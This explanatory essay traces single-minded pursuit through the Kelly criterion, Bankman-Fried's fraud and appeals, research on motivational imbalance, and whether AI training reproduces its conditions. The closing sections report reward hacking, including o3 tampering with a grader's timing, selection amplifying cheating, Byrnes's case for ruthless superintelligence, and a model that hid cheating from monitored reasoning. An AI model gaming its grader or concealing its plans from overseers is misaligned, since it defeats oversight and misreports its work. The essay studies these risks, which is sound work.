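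0.51 ln(1 + f) + 0.49 ln(1 − f), which is highest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), so f = 0.02.

The player should therefore stake 2% of his wealth each time.

| Rounds | Expected wealth, staking everything | Chance of having anything left | Expected wealth, staking 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 1.0004 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1.004 |
| 100 | 7.24 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.04 |

The Kelly player never goes broke. Even ten losses in a row would leave him with 82% of his money. But he typically needs about 3,500 rounds to double his wealth.

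He behaves as if he valued money the way Ana, the imaginary pianist whose enjoyment of each activity fades, values hours at the piano. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 2 to 4, and no possible gain makes up for losing everything. Ben, who never tires of the piano, would risk everything for a large enough gain.

Even returns that diminish much more slowly than Ana's can change the answer. The all-or-nothing bet is worth taking only if 0.51 times the value of 2 units is more than the value of 1 unit, so the second unit must do more than 96% as much good as the first. A donor who thinks his second billion would do 95% as much good as his first should turn the bet down. The Kelly rule isn't right for everyone either. As the economist Paul Samuelson argued, a person for whom money has linear value gives up expected value by following it.

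For a small donor, linear value is a reasonable assumption. The mosquito nets he pays for save about as many lives as those the previous donor bought, and if he goes broke, other donors will carry on. The assumption was weaker for Bankman-Fried, who was worth an estimated $24 billion before the bankruptcy, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall*. A donor that large can use up the best opportunities in a small field. Cowen's game doesn't support the assumption either, because nobody is left to carry on if the Earth disappears.

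### The fraud and the court cases

FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges into the exchange's code that let Alameda withdraw as much as it liked and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Judge Parker summarizes this and the other trial evidence for the appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

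When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's net assets shrank from more than $40 billion to about $10 billion, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. He also spent customers' money on investments, property and political donations while assuring the public that deposits were safe. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

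A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied under oath, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

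Bankman-Fried denies that he defrauded anyone. He told the jury that he had believed Alameda could repay FTX because it had $10 billion more in assets than it owed. He said his biggest mistake by far was having no team to manage risk. newmoney's *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ* reports that he more recently told an *Economist* podcast that FTX was a legitimate business and that his real failing was weakness toward the people who took it over.

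Some of his investments did very well. He bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and the bankruptcy managers sold it for $1.34 billion in 2024. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, notes that this helped repay customers, but that Bankman-Fried uses his own definition of solvency when he says FTX was solvent.

The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, holding that taking people's money by deception is fraud even if the taker keeps it only temporarily and honestly expects to return it. Kaplan had compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins. The comparison also holds under expected-value reasoning, since the quality of a bet depends on what the gambler knew when he placed it.

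In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he argues jurors should hear evidence about whether victims lost anything and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. MEAWW's *Where is Caroline Ellison now?* reports that the petition and a request for clemency were still pending in November, although President Trump had openly rejected the idea of helping Bankman-Fried.

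### Karnofsky and Ord on the danger of maximizing

Two months before FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022; EA is short for effective altruism). He argued that maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize the good they do, but they can't define or measure it reliably and they disagree about what it is. Someone who took the aim literally could easily damage things that matter without noticing. Karnofsky thought that most effective altruists avoided this because of their good judgment and moderate temperaments, and that the movement's ideas alone would not protect them.

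The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of the movement, returned to the subject after the collapse. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, he describes someone who takes up running, gets fitter and happier, and then decides that nothing matters except a faster time. The early gains require little sacrifice because people start with the easiest improvements. By the end, the only options left are the ones the runner was most reluctant to consider.

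Suppose that effort x, between 0 and 1, achieves a share 1 − (1 − x)² of the possible improvement, and that the rest of the runner's life keeps a share 1 − x of its value. At 80% effort she gets 96% of the improvement and keeps a fifth of the value of the rest of her life. Going to 100% adds the last 4% of the improvement and eliminates the value that remained. She should do this if running is all that matters, but it is a very bad trade if she is even slightly wrong about that.

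Ord has two further reasons for holding back. First, nobody knows which moral theory is correct. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, might approve of killing a million people to save a million and one, while nearly every other theory would condemn it. Someone with any doubt about utilitarianism should therefore refuse. Second, effective altruists work with people who have different values, and someone who insists on the last few percent of his own goal is a poor partner. Ord grants that extreme theories are less likely to repeat the prejudices of their time and so can reveal wrongs that ordinary opinion overlooks.

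These arguments count against single-minded agents more than against consistent ones like Ana. A person who gave some weight to honesty, freedom and several moral theories, and maximized the combination, would rarely let one value override the others. But she would still need roughly the right weights, and she would do badly if she left out something important.

### Would correct reasoning have forbidden the fraud?

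Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that Bankman-Fried applied their theory badly. They distinguish what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do. A person who keeps asking which cereal would make him happiest will probably end up less happy than one who just eats breakfast. People who calculate the benefits of each lie also tend to favour themselves. Ord gives the example of someone who takes a friend's possession because he decides it would create more happiness in his own hands. If people do more good by following a firm rule against stealing, a consequentialist should follow the rule.

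This reply holds if the numbers are realistic. Suppose that using customers' money would let a donor do 50% more good as long as nobody found out, but that discovery would destroy everything he had built. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the chance of keeping the secret for five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The expected result is 0.59 × 1.5 ≈ 0.89, which is worse than the 1 he would get by staying honest, even before counting the harm to customers. But if he believes the risk is 3% a year, the result is 0.86 × 1.5 ≈ 1.29, and fraud looks like a good bet. Fraud fails the calculation only if he is honest with himself about the risk, and he has the most to gain from a low estimate. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught," according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*.

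Bankman-Fried seems to have known this reply and rejected it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, Ellison testified that he thought the usual utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't work. He had replaced many ordinary values with one simple principle, a process that the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. The militants in Atran's studies would not give up what they held sacred for any amount of money. If Ellison's account is right, Bankman-Fried was willing to break any rule when he judged the gain large enough.

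The reply therefore works better as a defense of consequentialism than as reassurance to people who have to deal with someone who believes it. Someone who keeps promises only because doing so usually leads to better outcomes will look for exceptions, and others can't check his calculations. He would be easier to trust if he treated the rule as settled and didn't recalculate when more was at stake.

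### Cause or excuse

At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer Marc Mukasey said his client made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that, if so, Bankman-Fried would do it again whenever he thought the math justified it, as Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports. Both men treated expected-value reasoning as the cause of the crime. Judge Kaplan partly agreed, saying that Bankman-Fried had bet on expected value and weighed the risk of getting caught against the likely gains. He concluded, "It's his nature," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

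Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that the doctrine made a difference. She said that working with Bankman-Fried made her more willing to lie and steal, and that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would later send false balance sheets to lenders. If his ideas had that effect on her, they could have affected him in the same way. But she too had a reason to blame her crimes on someone else's ideas.

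There is also evidence that he used his ideals for show. Ellison testified that he thought his messy hair and Toyota Corolla helped his public image, and a colleague described arranging for important visitors to find him asleep on a beanbag, according to Exame. Days after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether the ethics talk had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it. Futurism treats the exchange as an admission, but his answer was ambiguous. Kaplan thought he wanted political influence, and Fortune (2024) puts his political donations at more than $93 million, but an altruist could want influence too.

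Many people have committed fraud without a philosophy motivating them. A business owner who can't repay his lenders will lose the company if he is honest, but might save it with someone else's money. Bernard Madoff had no theory about the greatest good when he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money.

How Bankman-Fried handled unwelcome information may reveal more than what he said about ethics. By his own account, FTX had no chief risk officer. Someone maximizing expected value would have hired one, since the salary was tiny compared with the billions at risk. When customers' money was missing, he asked FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, to find legal justifications. Sun testified that Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts didn't support them. This looks more like a search for excuses than a calculation of expected value.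 He may have sincerely wanted to do good, but he did not use expected value to find out whether he should stop. Believing in expected-value maximization probably did more to weaken his objections to fraud than to give him a motive for it.

### Applying the tests to Bankman-Fried

On Bankman-Fried's stated view, no amount of money would ever be enough, because value rises linearly with money and the last billion is worth as much as the first. His behaviour was mostly consistent with this view. Alameda kept borrowing and investing when he was already among the richest people of his age in the world.

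It is harder to say whether he put this goal above his others. He gave up his own safety and his customers' to keep his companies growing. But the appeals court found that he spent customers' money on personal property and a lavish lifestyle, whereas a strict altruist would have given it away. His friends and employees obstructed him less than Stalin's did, because many of them helped him. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he often objected to the large sums spent on property, celebrities and stadiums, and wanted to resign when he learned of the missing billions.

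Bankman-Fried accepted means that most people would reject, including lying to lenders and falsifying records. He planned years ahead, intending to earn first and give later, but he ran his companies with so few safeguards that one published balance sheet was enough to start their collapse. A careful money maximizer would have kept enough cash to survive a run on the exchange. He stopped only when customers forced him to by asking for their money back.

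Bankman-Fried still says he wants to earn money in order to donate it. In an interview on 20 November 2026, he said he would like to do so again after his release from prison and would consider working in AI, cryptocurrency or finance, according to BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback?*. He acknowledged that his extremely bad reputation was an obstacle. He can't act on these plans now, and because he is seeking clemency, he has reason to present himself as a philanthropist.

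## What the human cases have in common

Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the psychology of extremism* that extreme diets, addictions, infatuations, dangerous sports and political violence all come from the same process, motivational imbalance. Most people have several basic needs, such as food, safety, company and respect, and each need rules out some ways of satisfying the others. A hungry person who also cares about health won't eat spoiled meat. If one need becomes dominant, the others restrain the person less, and the person starts to accept acts they used to reject. These acts are called extreme because most people avoid sacrificing so many of their other needs.

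Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz (2021), in *The Call of the Wild*, extend the claim to devoted humanitarians and athletes, and describe two ways the imbalance can arise. One need may become so strong that it crowds out the rest, or the rest may weaken because the person no longer expects to satisfy them. Ana, the imaginary pianist, would go from 60 hours of practice to 99 whether the piano became 66 times as important to her or her friends became 66 times less important. Lalande and colleagues (2017) found some evidence that weak alternatives matter, since people whose needs went unmet in other parts of life were more likely to pursue a favourite activity obsessively.

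### Experiments on lunch, flies and unfairness

The most direct evidence comes from five experiments in *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011). *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (Kruglanski, 2018) describes one in which students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight listed foods they might eat for lunch. The experimenters first strengthened some students' commitment to enjoying food, and those students listed more foods than the others. The extra foods were tastier but higher in calories. Another experiment found that the lists grew longer because the goal of controlling weight had weakened, as the theory predicts.

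*The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, a dissertation on the same question, found that a second goal narrowed people's options when finding something that served both goals seemed moderately hard, but not when it seemed nearly hopeless. A person may therefore ignore the limits a second goal sets because they see no way to respect them, even if they care about that goal as much as before. An executive who can find no honest way to save his company may be in that position.

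Animals also set some needs aside when another becomes urgent. Kruglanski cites hungry fruit flies, which accept more bitter food because their taste cells respond less to bitterness, and mice, in which many of the brain cells active in fights go quiet around females. He concedes that these states usually end once the animal has met the need. He thinks people can stay in them for years because they have stories that justify the pursuit and friends who believe them. The experiments on animals and on students' lunches therefore support the idea that goals compete, but they offer little evidence about why some people devote decades to one goal.

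Other experiments threaten people's sense that they matter. Kruglanski considers the need to matter the main need behind violent extremism. *Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) describes experiments by Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) in which American adults who recalled a humiliation reported a stronger wish for certainty, and that wish was associated with more extreme political views.

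Resta, Ellenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Ambition and extreme behavior*, asked 193 Italian adults to describe either three unfair experiences or ordinary things such as their last meal. The participants then rated how much they would sacrifice for a goal they cared about, for example whether they would pursue it even if their loved ones rejected them. Ambitious people said they would sacrifice more, but the link was clear only among those who had recalled unfairness. The result for ambitious people only just reached statistical significance, and recalling unfairness did not make people more willing to sacrifice overall. Nobody in either set of experiments actually had to give anything up.

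### The extreme personality

*Extremism and the Extreme Personality* (Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz, 2023) proposes that some people are more prone to motivational imbalance than others. Researchers measure this trait with the Extremism Scale, which asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. One statement describes what the person does after deciding on something: "I go for it like my life depended on it." Scores from tests taken 4 to 10 weeks apart have a correlation of 0.74, so the trait is fairly stable.

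Aruguete, Grieve and colleagues (2024), in *The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship*, gave the scale to 399 American students. Scores accounted for 17% of the differences in how strongly the students worshipped a favourite celebrity, compared with 11% for a measure of passion. Altungy, Navarro-McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *How personal significance, collective narcissism, and willingness to sacrifice shape extreme personalities*, studied 328 members of the Spanish public and 222 prisoners, nearly all men. They tried to predict extreme personality from the wish to matter, belief in the superiority of one's group, and willingness to make sacrifices. Their best models explained about 8% of the differences among the public and 25% among the prisoners. The wish to matter would probably explain more if it were the main source of an extreme personality.

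*Irrational Beliefs and Personality Traits as Psychological Mechanisms* notes that earlier personality tests could not distinguish people who would commit extremist acts from those who would not. The Extremism Scale would improve on those tests if it predicted what people later gave up for a goal, but students' feelings about celebrities are weak evidence that it does.

### Is imbalance hard to sustain?

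*To the Fringe and Back* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2017) argues that single-minded people are rare because neglecting basic needs is unpleasant and few people keep doing it. It cites research showing that criminal careers are usually brief and that people stay in militant far-right groups for ten years on average. Ten years is a long time, though, given that half of people dependent on cocaine stop being dependent within about five.

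The claim that extremism is rare is also partly true by definition. Kruglanski and colleagues define extremism as a willful departure from what most people do in the same situation, so behaviour that most people adopted would not qualify. Kruglanski allows for exceptions, such as wars in which most of a population has to fight. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure imbalance independently of how unusual the behaviour is, and then count how many people stay imbalanced and for how long.

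Kruglanski and Moskalenko (2025), in *Psychology of the Extreme*, bring the theory to general readers, with cases including gamblers, terrorists and scientists. In their essay about the book, they compare Mahatma Gandhi with Osama bin Laden. Both came from privileged families, were isolated when young and gave up comfort for a cause. Gandhi's devotion also hurt his wife and son, because he rejected Western medicine. Moskalenko and Kruglanski think the two men had similar minds but very different purposes. However, they chose both men because of what they became, and many lonely young men from privileged families lead ordinary lives.

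Moskalenko says in the Maryland Today article *New Book Asks Us to Confront Extremism in the World* that a kind of social isolation is the hallmark of extremism. This fits Dave, but not Erdős, who had about 500 co-authors, or the jihadists who joined with their friends. The essay's description is better: extremists come to feel welcome only among people who share their devotion.

### Does the theory only redescribe the behaviour?

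If the only evidence that one need dominates Dave's life is that he sacrifices everything else for heroin, the dominant need can't explain the sacrifice. Kruglanski also counts the craving for a drug as an acquired need, so almost any goal could qualify as a need. He traces militants' desire for revenge, loyalty to a leader, hope of paradise and even the payments to bombers' families to the wish to matter. He reasons that a man who provides for his family earns its gratitude and admiration. If money counts as a form of significance, it is hard to think of a motive that would contradict the theory.

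Researchers avoid this circularity when they change a need and then observe behaviour. The lunch experiments did this. The clinics that paid cocaine users to stay abstinent did it too, in effect, because the payments strengthened a competing goal and drug use fell. The theory is more useful for predicting such changes than for explaining a person's life in hindsight.

Some of the cases fit poorly with the theory that one goal overrides a person's other concerns. Thirteen Canadian athletes said they would take a legal drug that would kill them in five years, but refused an illegal one that was safe. If winning had overridden their other concerns, they should have given up the rule against doping before their wish to live. Cheating may have spoiled the victory for them, but this explanation supports the theory only if researchers can tell in advance which rules are part of the goal and which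 merely limit it.

People in the same movement can also want different things. *Measuring extremist archetypes* describes types of right-wing extremist that the researcher Bjørgo identified, including activists who care about ideology and "fellow travelers" who want friendship and acceptance. Kruglanski could say that a different need dominates each type. His theory would still hold, but the particular need would then explain more of their behaviour than the imbalance does.

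### Six conditions

Motivational imbalance describes a state of mind, but the circumstances that produced it differ greatly across the seven cases. Six conditions recur:

- The reward signal does not fade if each further step feels as good, or scores as highly, as the steps before it.
- A person loses competing rewards when other things they could have, such as company or work, disappear or stop pleasing them.
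- A target is measurable if the person can see progress toward it as a number or a rank.
- A group approves of the pursuit when people whose opinion matters to the person praise it.
- A process selects the most single-minded if people who care about other things are more likely to drop out or lose.
- There are few checks on means when nobody who objects to a person's methods can stop them.

| Case | Reward does not fade | Competing rewards lost | Measurable target | Group approves | Selection | Few checks on means |
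|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and cocaine addiction | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Gambling on dopamine drugs | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Anorexia nervosa | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first | No | No |
| Olympic champions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Militants | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Stalin | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
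| Bankman-Fried | Yes, by his own account | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

No condition is clearly present in all seven cases. In some patients with Parkinson's disease, a drug that alters the reward signal seems to be enough to start the gambling, even though they still have their homes, marriages and savings. The three medical cases depend mostly on changes inside the person, while approval, selection and weak checks matter more in the others.

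How much harm someone does seems to depend more on the checks they face than on how badly they want something. Dave may have wanted heroin more than Bankman-Fried wanted money, but he could rob only people who let him into their homes. Stalin faced fewer checks because he controlled the police.

Many of the entries are rough judgments. The table also can't test the six conditions, because the conditions come from the same seven cases. Most schoolchildren have a measurable target in their grades and parents who approve of good ones, yet few care only about grades. Someone who studied only those few would find both conditions every time and might conclude that they cause obsession.

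### Pull, foresight and rules

| Case | Wins against other goals | Never fills up | Plans far ahead | Accepts any means | Survives a change of circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and cocaine addiction | Often, if alternatives are weak | For a few hours only | No | Some users do | Often not |
| Gambling on dopamine drugs | In severe cases | Not measured | No | Unclear | No, usually ends with the drug |
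| Anorexia nervosa | Usually | Yes | Days, rarely years | Little evidence | Often |
| Olympic champions | Usually | Mostly | Yes | No | Until the body gives out |
| Militants | Usually | Depends on the cause | Leaders do | Many, but not all | Often |
| Stalin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost any | Yes |
| Bankman-Fried | Partly | Yes, by his own account | Partly | Many | Not yet clear |

Addicts feel the strongest pull toward their goal and plan the least far ahead, and the two may be connected. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that impulsive people can easily begin an extreme pursuit but rarely keep it up, since doing so probably takes a lot of energy. A long plan also requires health, money and allies, which someone who gives up everything for the next dose soon loses. But samples drawn from clinics may exaggerate the connection, because a heroin user who plans well might keep his job, pay for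 his drugs and never appear in a clinic.

Militants and rulers plan furthest ahead, but they have several goals. Militants may fight for their comrades as much as for the cause. Stalin does best on the five tests, but he may have wanted power, communism and safety at once. If so, he was more like Ana than he seems. A person with several goals can behave relentlessly as long as the same actions serve them all, and taking control of the police would have served all three of Stalin's.

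Champions can be as patient as rulers, but most follow the rules of their sport. This is partly because other people decide what counts as winning, whereas a dictator can hold power without anyone certifying it.

None of the seven cases combines an addict's craving with a ruler's long-term planning. Anorexia comes closest among the illnesses, because patients can keep to a difficult plan for months, but few plan years ahead.

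### What ends the pursuit

Kruglanski and colleagues describe three ways back to a balanced life. The dominant need can weaken, other concerns can grow stronger, or the person can realize that extreme behaviour doesn't serve the need. For example, a life-threatening illness may make an ambitious person care more about health. People also need the ability to live differently. A former criminal may need a trade, and an extreme dieter may have to learn to eat normally.

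None of the seven cases includes a clear example of someone who stopped because they were satisfied. A dose of heroin satisfies for hours, a gold medal perhaps for weeks, and a lower weight hardly at all. The Parkinson's patient who stops taking a dopamine agonist comes closest to a cure that weakens the need itself.

Some pursuits end only through illness or death. Stalin and Erdős kept going until they died, and nearly half of the heroin users whom Hser and colleagues traced died within 33 years. Ageing also forces athletes to retire.

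Other people stop many of those who pursue a single goal above all else. Families take daughters with anorexia to hospital, and FTX's customers ended Bankman-Fried's business by asking for their money back. Clinics and customers had this power because the patient and the company depended on them. By 1937 Stalin had made sure that nobody around him had such power over him.

Restoring alternatives works best for people who had lost them. Soldiers who came home from Vietnam had jobs and families again, and cocaine users responded to modest vouchers. The same approach would have been useless with Stalin, who could already have almost anything he wanted. Militants often leave because they lose faith in the group, and less because something else attracts them. Even then, leaving is hard, because losing a mission, an identity and a community at once can feel like a kind of death, as Moskalenko and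 Kruglanski write. They also write that people who have given up a great deal become more committed because they want to believe the sacrifice was worthwhile.

### Cause or selection

Each condition might occur alongside single-mindedness because it makes people single-minded, or only because it attracts or favours people who already were. Weak checks might also just let people act on wishes they already had. Interviewing successful people afterwards can't show which of these explanations is right.

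Random assignment can show whether a condition causes a change in behavior, and researchers have used it for some of these conditions. Silverman and colleagues varied whether payment depended on abstinence, so their result is good evidence that competing rewards change drug use. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some students more power than others, and the powerful ones behaved more corruptly. The men in Barcelona also changed their answers after seeing false ratings, but that study had no comparison group, so the evidence about group approval is weaker.

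There is little evidence that a measurable target causes anything. Gremillion's argument that frequent, precise weighing can prolong anorexia is plausible, and a clinic could test it by weighing every patient daily for safety but randomly choosing which patients see their weight. If the patients who saw it recovered more slowly, selection could not explain the difference.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years in a guerrilla army or on an Olympic team, but they can measure how single-minded recruits are when they join. Suppose 1,000 recruits average 3 on a seven-point scale of single-mindedness, and the 200 who remain five years later average 5. If those 200 averaged 4.5 when they joined, selection accounts for 1.5 points of the 2-point gap, and the other 0.5 came later. Researchers would also have to follow the 800 who left. If their scores also rose by 0.5, growing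 older might explain the change better than anything the organization did.

Imperfect tests can also make people seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose a coach picks recruits who score 2 points above average on the Extremism Scale. If the correlation between one test and the next is 0.74 and the spread of scores stays the same, their mean score on a second test would be only about 1.5 points above average (0.74 × 2 = 1.48). A researcher might wrongly conclude that training had made them more moderate. Testing a similar group who scored just as high but received no training would prevent this mistake.

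## Whether AI training reproduces these conditions

AI developers can train two copies of the same system and change only one condition, which nobody can do with people. In principle, this makes it easier to learn what produces single-mindedness in machines than in people. Four of the six conditions could arise during training: a reward signal that does not fade, the loss of competing rewards, a measurable target, and selection. The other two, an approving group and few checks on the means used, depend more on how people use the system after training.

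### How developers train a language model

A language model is a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers in three stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "Paris" a 20% chance after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 1.61; at 90%, it is 0.11. A model can keep the penalty low across trillions of words only by capturing what people know and what they tend to want, since both affect what they write. The resulting model has no settled character and can continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well.

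The second stage gives it one. Developers train the model to imitate sample conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. People then compare pairs of its answers, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more likely.

In the third stage, the model practises on tasks that a computer can grade, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. It makes many attempts at each task, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can run millions of them.

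The reward in this process is a number that the procedure uses to adjust the model's parameters. A gambler experiences a win and may return to the casino for another, whereas a model may never detect its score. The adjustments also usually stop before customers use the model.

### A reward signal that does not fade

AI training has no equivalent of feeling full after a meal. A grader gives the ten-thousandth correct program the same score as the first, and the model doesn't get tired of writing programs.

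However, the effect of the score fades as the model improves. Suppose a model uses the right method with probability p, and the grader gives 1 for the right method and 0 for the wrong one. In standard training, the average push toward the right method is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. A model that nearly always succeeds has almost nothing left to learn from the task, like the animal in Redish's model that has learned to expect its food. In Redish's model, a drug always produces a minimum learning signal, so its value grows forever. Ordinary training has no such minimum.

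Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no top score. If developers reward each improvement on the previous best, the target moves whenever the model reaches it, as the target weight does for many patients with anorexia. Even then, the model might learn either to stop after a reasonable effort or to continue as long as the score can rise, depending on how developers limit its time.

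### The loss of competing rewards

When a model practises on graded tasks, the grade may be almost all that counts. If a program is graded only on whether it passes its tests, for example, clear explanations and consideration for the user add nothing to its score.

A disposition that nobody rewards changes only if training alters the parameters behind it. This can happen by accident, because the same parameters serve many purposes, or because the disposition lowers the score. Politeness doesn't lower the score. But a model that admits it couldn't solve a problem gets zero, while a wrong answer that fools the grader gets full marks. Training on automatic graders could therefore weaken this kind of honesty first and leave politeness intact.

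Developers can also add competing rewards. One common method subtracts a penalty when the model's answers drift away from those it gave before:

total reward = score − β × drift.

The larger the penalty weight β, the more the model must gain on the task for a change in its behaviour to outweigh the penalty. Clinics did something similar when they paid cocaine users for clean urine samples. Those payments eventually stop, but a developer can keep the penalty in place throughout training.

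### A measurable target

The closest match between training and the human cases is the measurable target, since a grader has to turn what the developers want into a number. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the number is only approximately right. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models to predict its ratings. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. When they did this by picking the best of many answers, true quality followed roughly

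d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers had moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. The smaller models' ratings kept rising after quality had started to fall, much as a dieter's progress on the scale continues after her health has begun to suffer.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the grader was meant to measure. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. In one case the model interfered with how the grader measured time so that its program looked fast. METR noted that the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set but generally couldn't in the second. The tasks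 differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it resembles the proposed test of whether seeing their weight prolongs patients' anorexia.

### Selection

In the earlier example, single-minded swimmers made up a growing share of the field because others dropped out. Training instead selects among attempts by one model. Suppose the model cheats on 1 in 1,000 attempts and always passes the tests when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If each round's attempts have the same mix of cheating and honest work as the attempts that passed in the round before, the odds of cheating grow fivefold each round.

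| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 6 | 94% |

Real training is more gradual, and developers try to catch cheating, but the example shows why a rare habit can become the usual one. Selection didn't change any of the swimmers, but training changes the model, so selecting ruthless behaviour in a model also makes the model ruthless. Training cannot strengthen cheating, however, if the model never tries to cheat.

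Developers also select among finished models, releasing a version that scores well and that people like to use. This favours agreeable models, as well as models that behave well mainly when tested, if the tests can't distinguish them from models that behave well consistently.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how a machine could found companies or invent new sciences, since it couldn't do so by choosing actions at random. He argues that only two explanations work in practice. The first is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. The second is imitating people who already have the skill.

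A search of the first kind will use any means that the programmers failed to rule out. Byrnes thinks it turns mild aims into ruthless ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying." He argues that language models mostly aren't ruthless because they got nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and most people aren't ruthless.

People pursue consequences too, but Byrnes thinks most of them aren't ruthless because they have an inborn reward for others' approval, which he calls approval reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he suggests that it operates thousands of times a day and is the main source of the goals people endorse having. Someone may want candy but wish they didn't, because the craving comes from taste and the wish comes from their idea of the sort of person others would admire. An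 agent without approval reward would rarely have such a conflict. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep wanting that, since changing its mind would leave cancer uncured.

One of Byrnes's examples is earning to give, the plan Bankman-Fried adopted. Byrnes says most people who hear of it assume the person really wants the salary, because they rarely see anyone follow an unpopular plan for the sake of distant results. He thinks earning to give became more common because a community formed that admired it.

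The human cases support only part of this account. Some patients who gambled while taking dopamine drugs seem to have cared what others thought but gambled anyway. Wanting approval seems to limit what people will do to reach a goal more than it keeps one goal from taking over.

Several readers disputed the step from today's language models to later systems. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that a model built on imitation might learn to pursue consequences while keeping human-like goals. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, a period in which humanity invented science and industry without outside help. He thinks today's models couldn't do the same, and that any models that could would have to keep updating their parameters with their own discoveries. These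 models would need an objective to tell good discoveries from bad ones, he argued, and its influence would eventually outweigh whatever they had learned from people.

If the original human text counts as 100 units of training and the sealed models add 100 units of their own every year, human text would make up 10% of the total after nine years and 1% after 99. Another reader proposed that developers continue character training throughout. If they devoted a tenth of each year's training to it, human text and character training together would never fall below 10% of the total. Whether that is enough depends on how strongly the objective rewards bad character, which this arithmetic doesn't measure.

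A third reader argued that ruthlessness is a poor strategy. Someone who pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could would end up with few friends, because people read one another well. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than friends watch each other, and can partly inspect its internal workings. Byrnes replied that a capable system would work out what its overseers were looking for, and that training it against signs of scheming would teach it to hide them. Some evidence supports the second point. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

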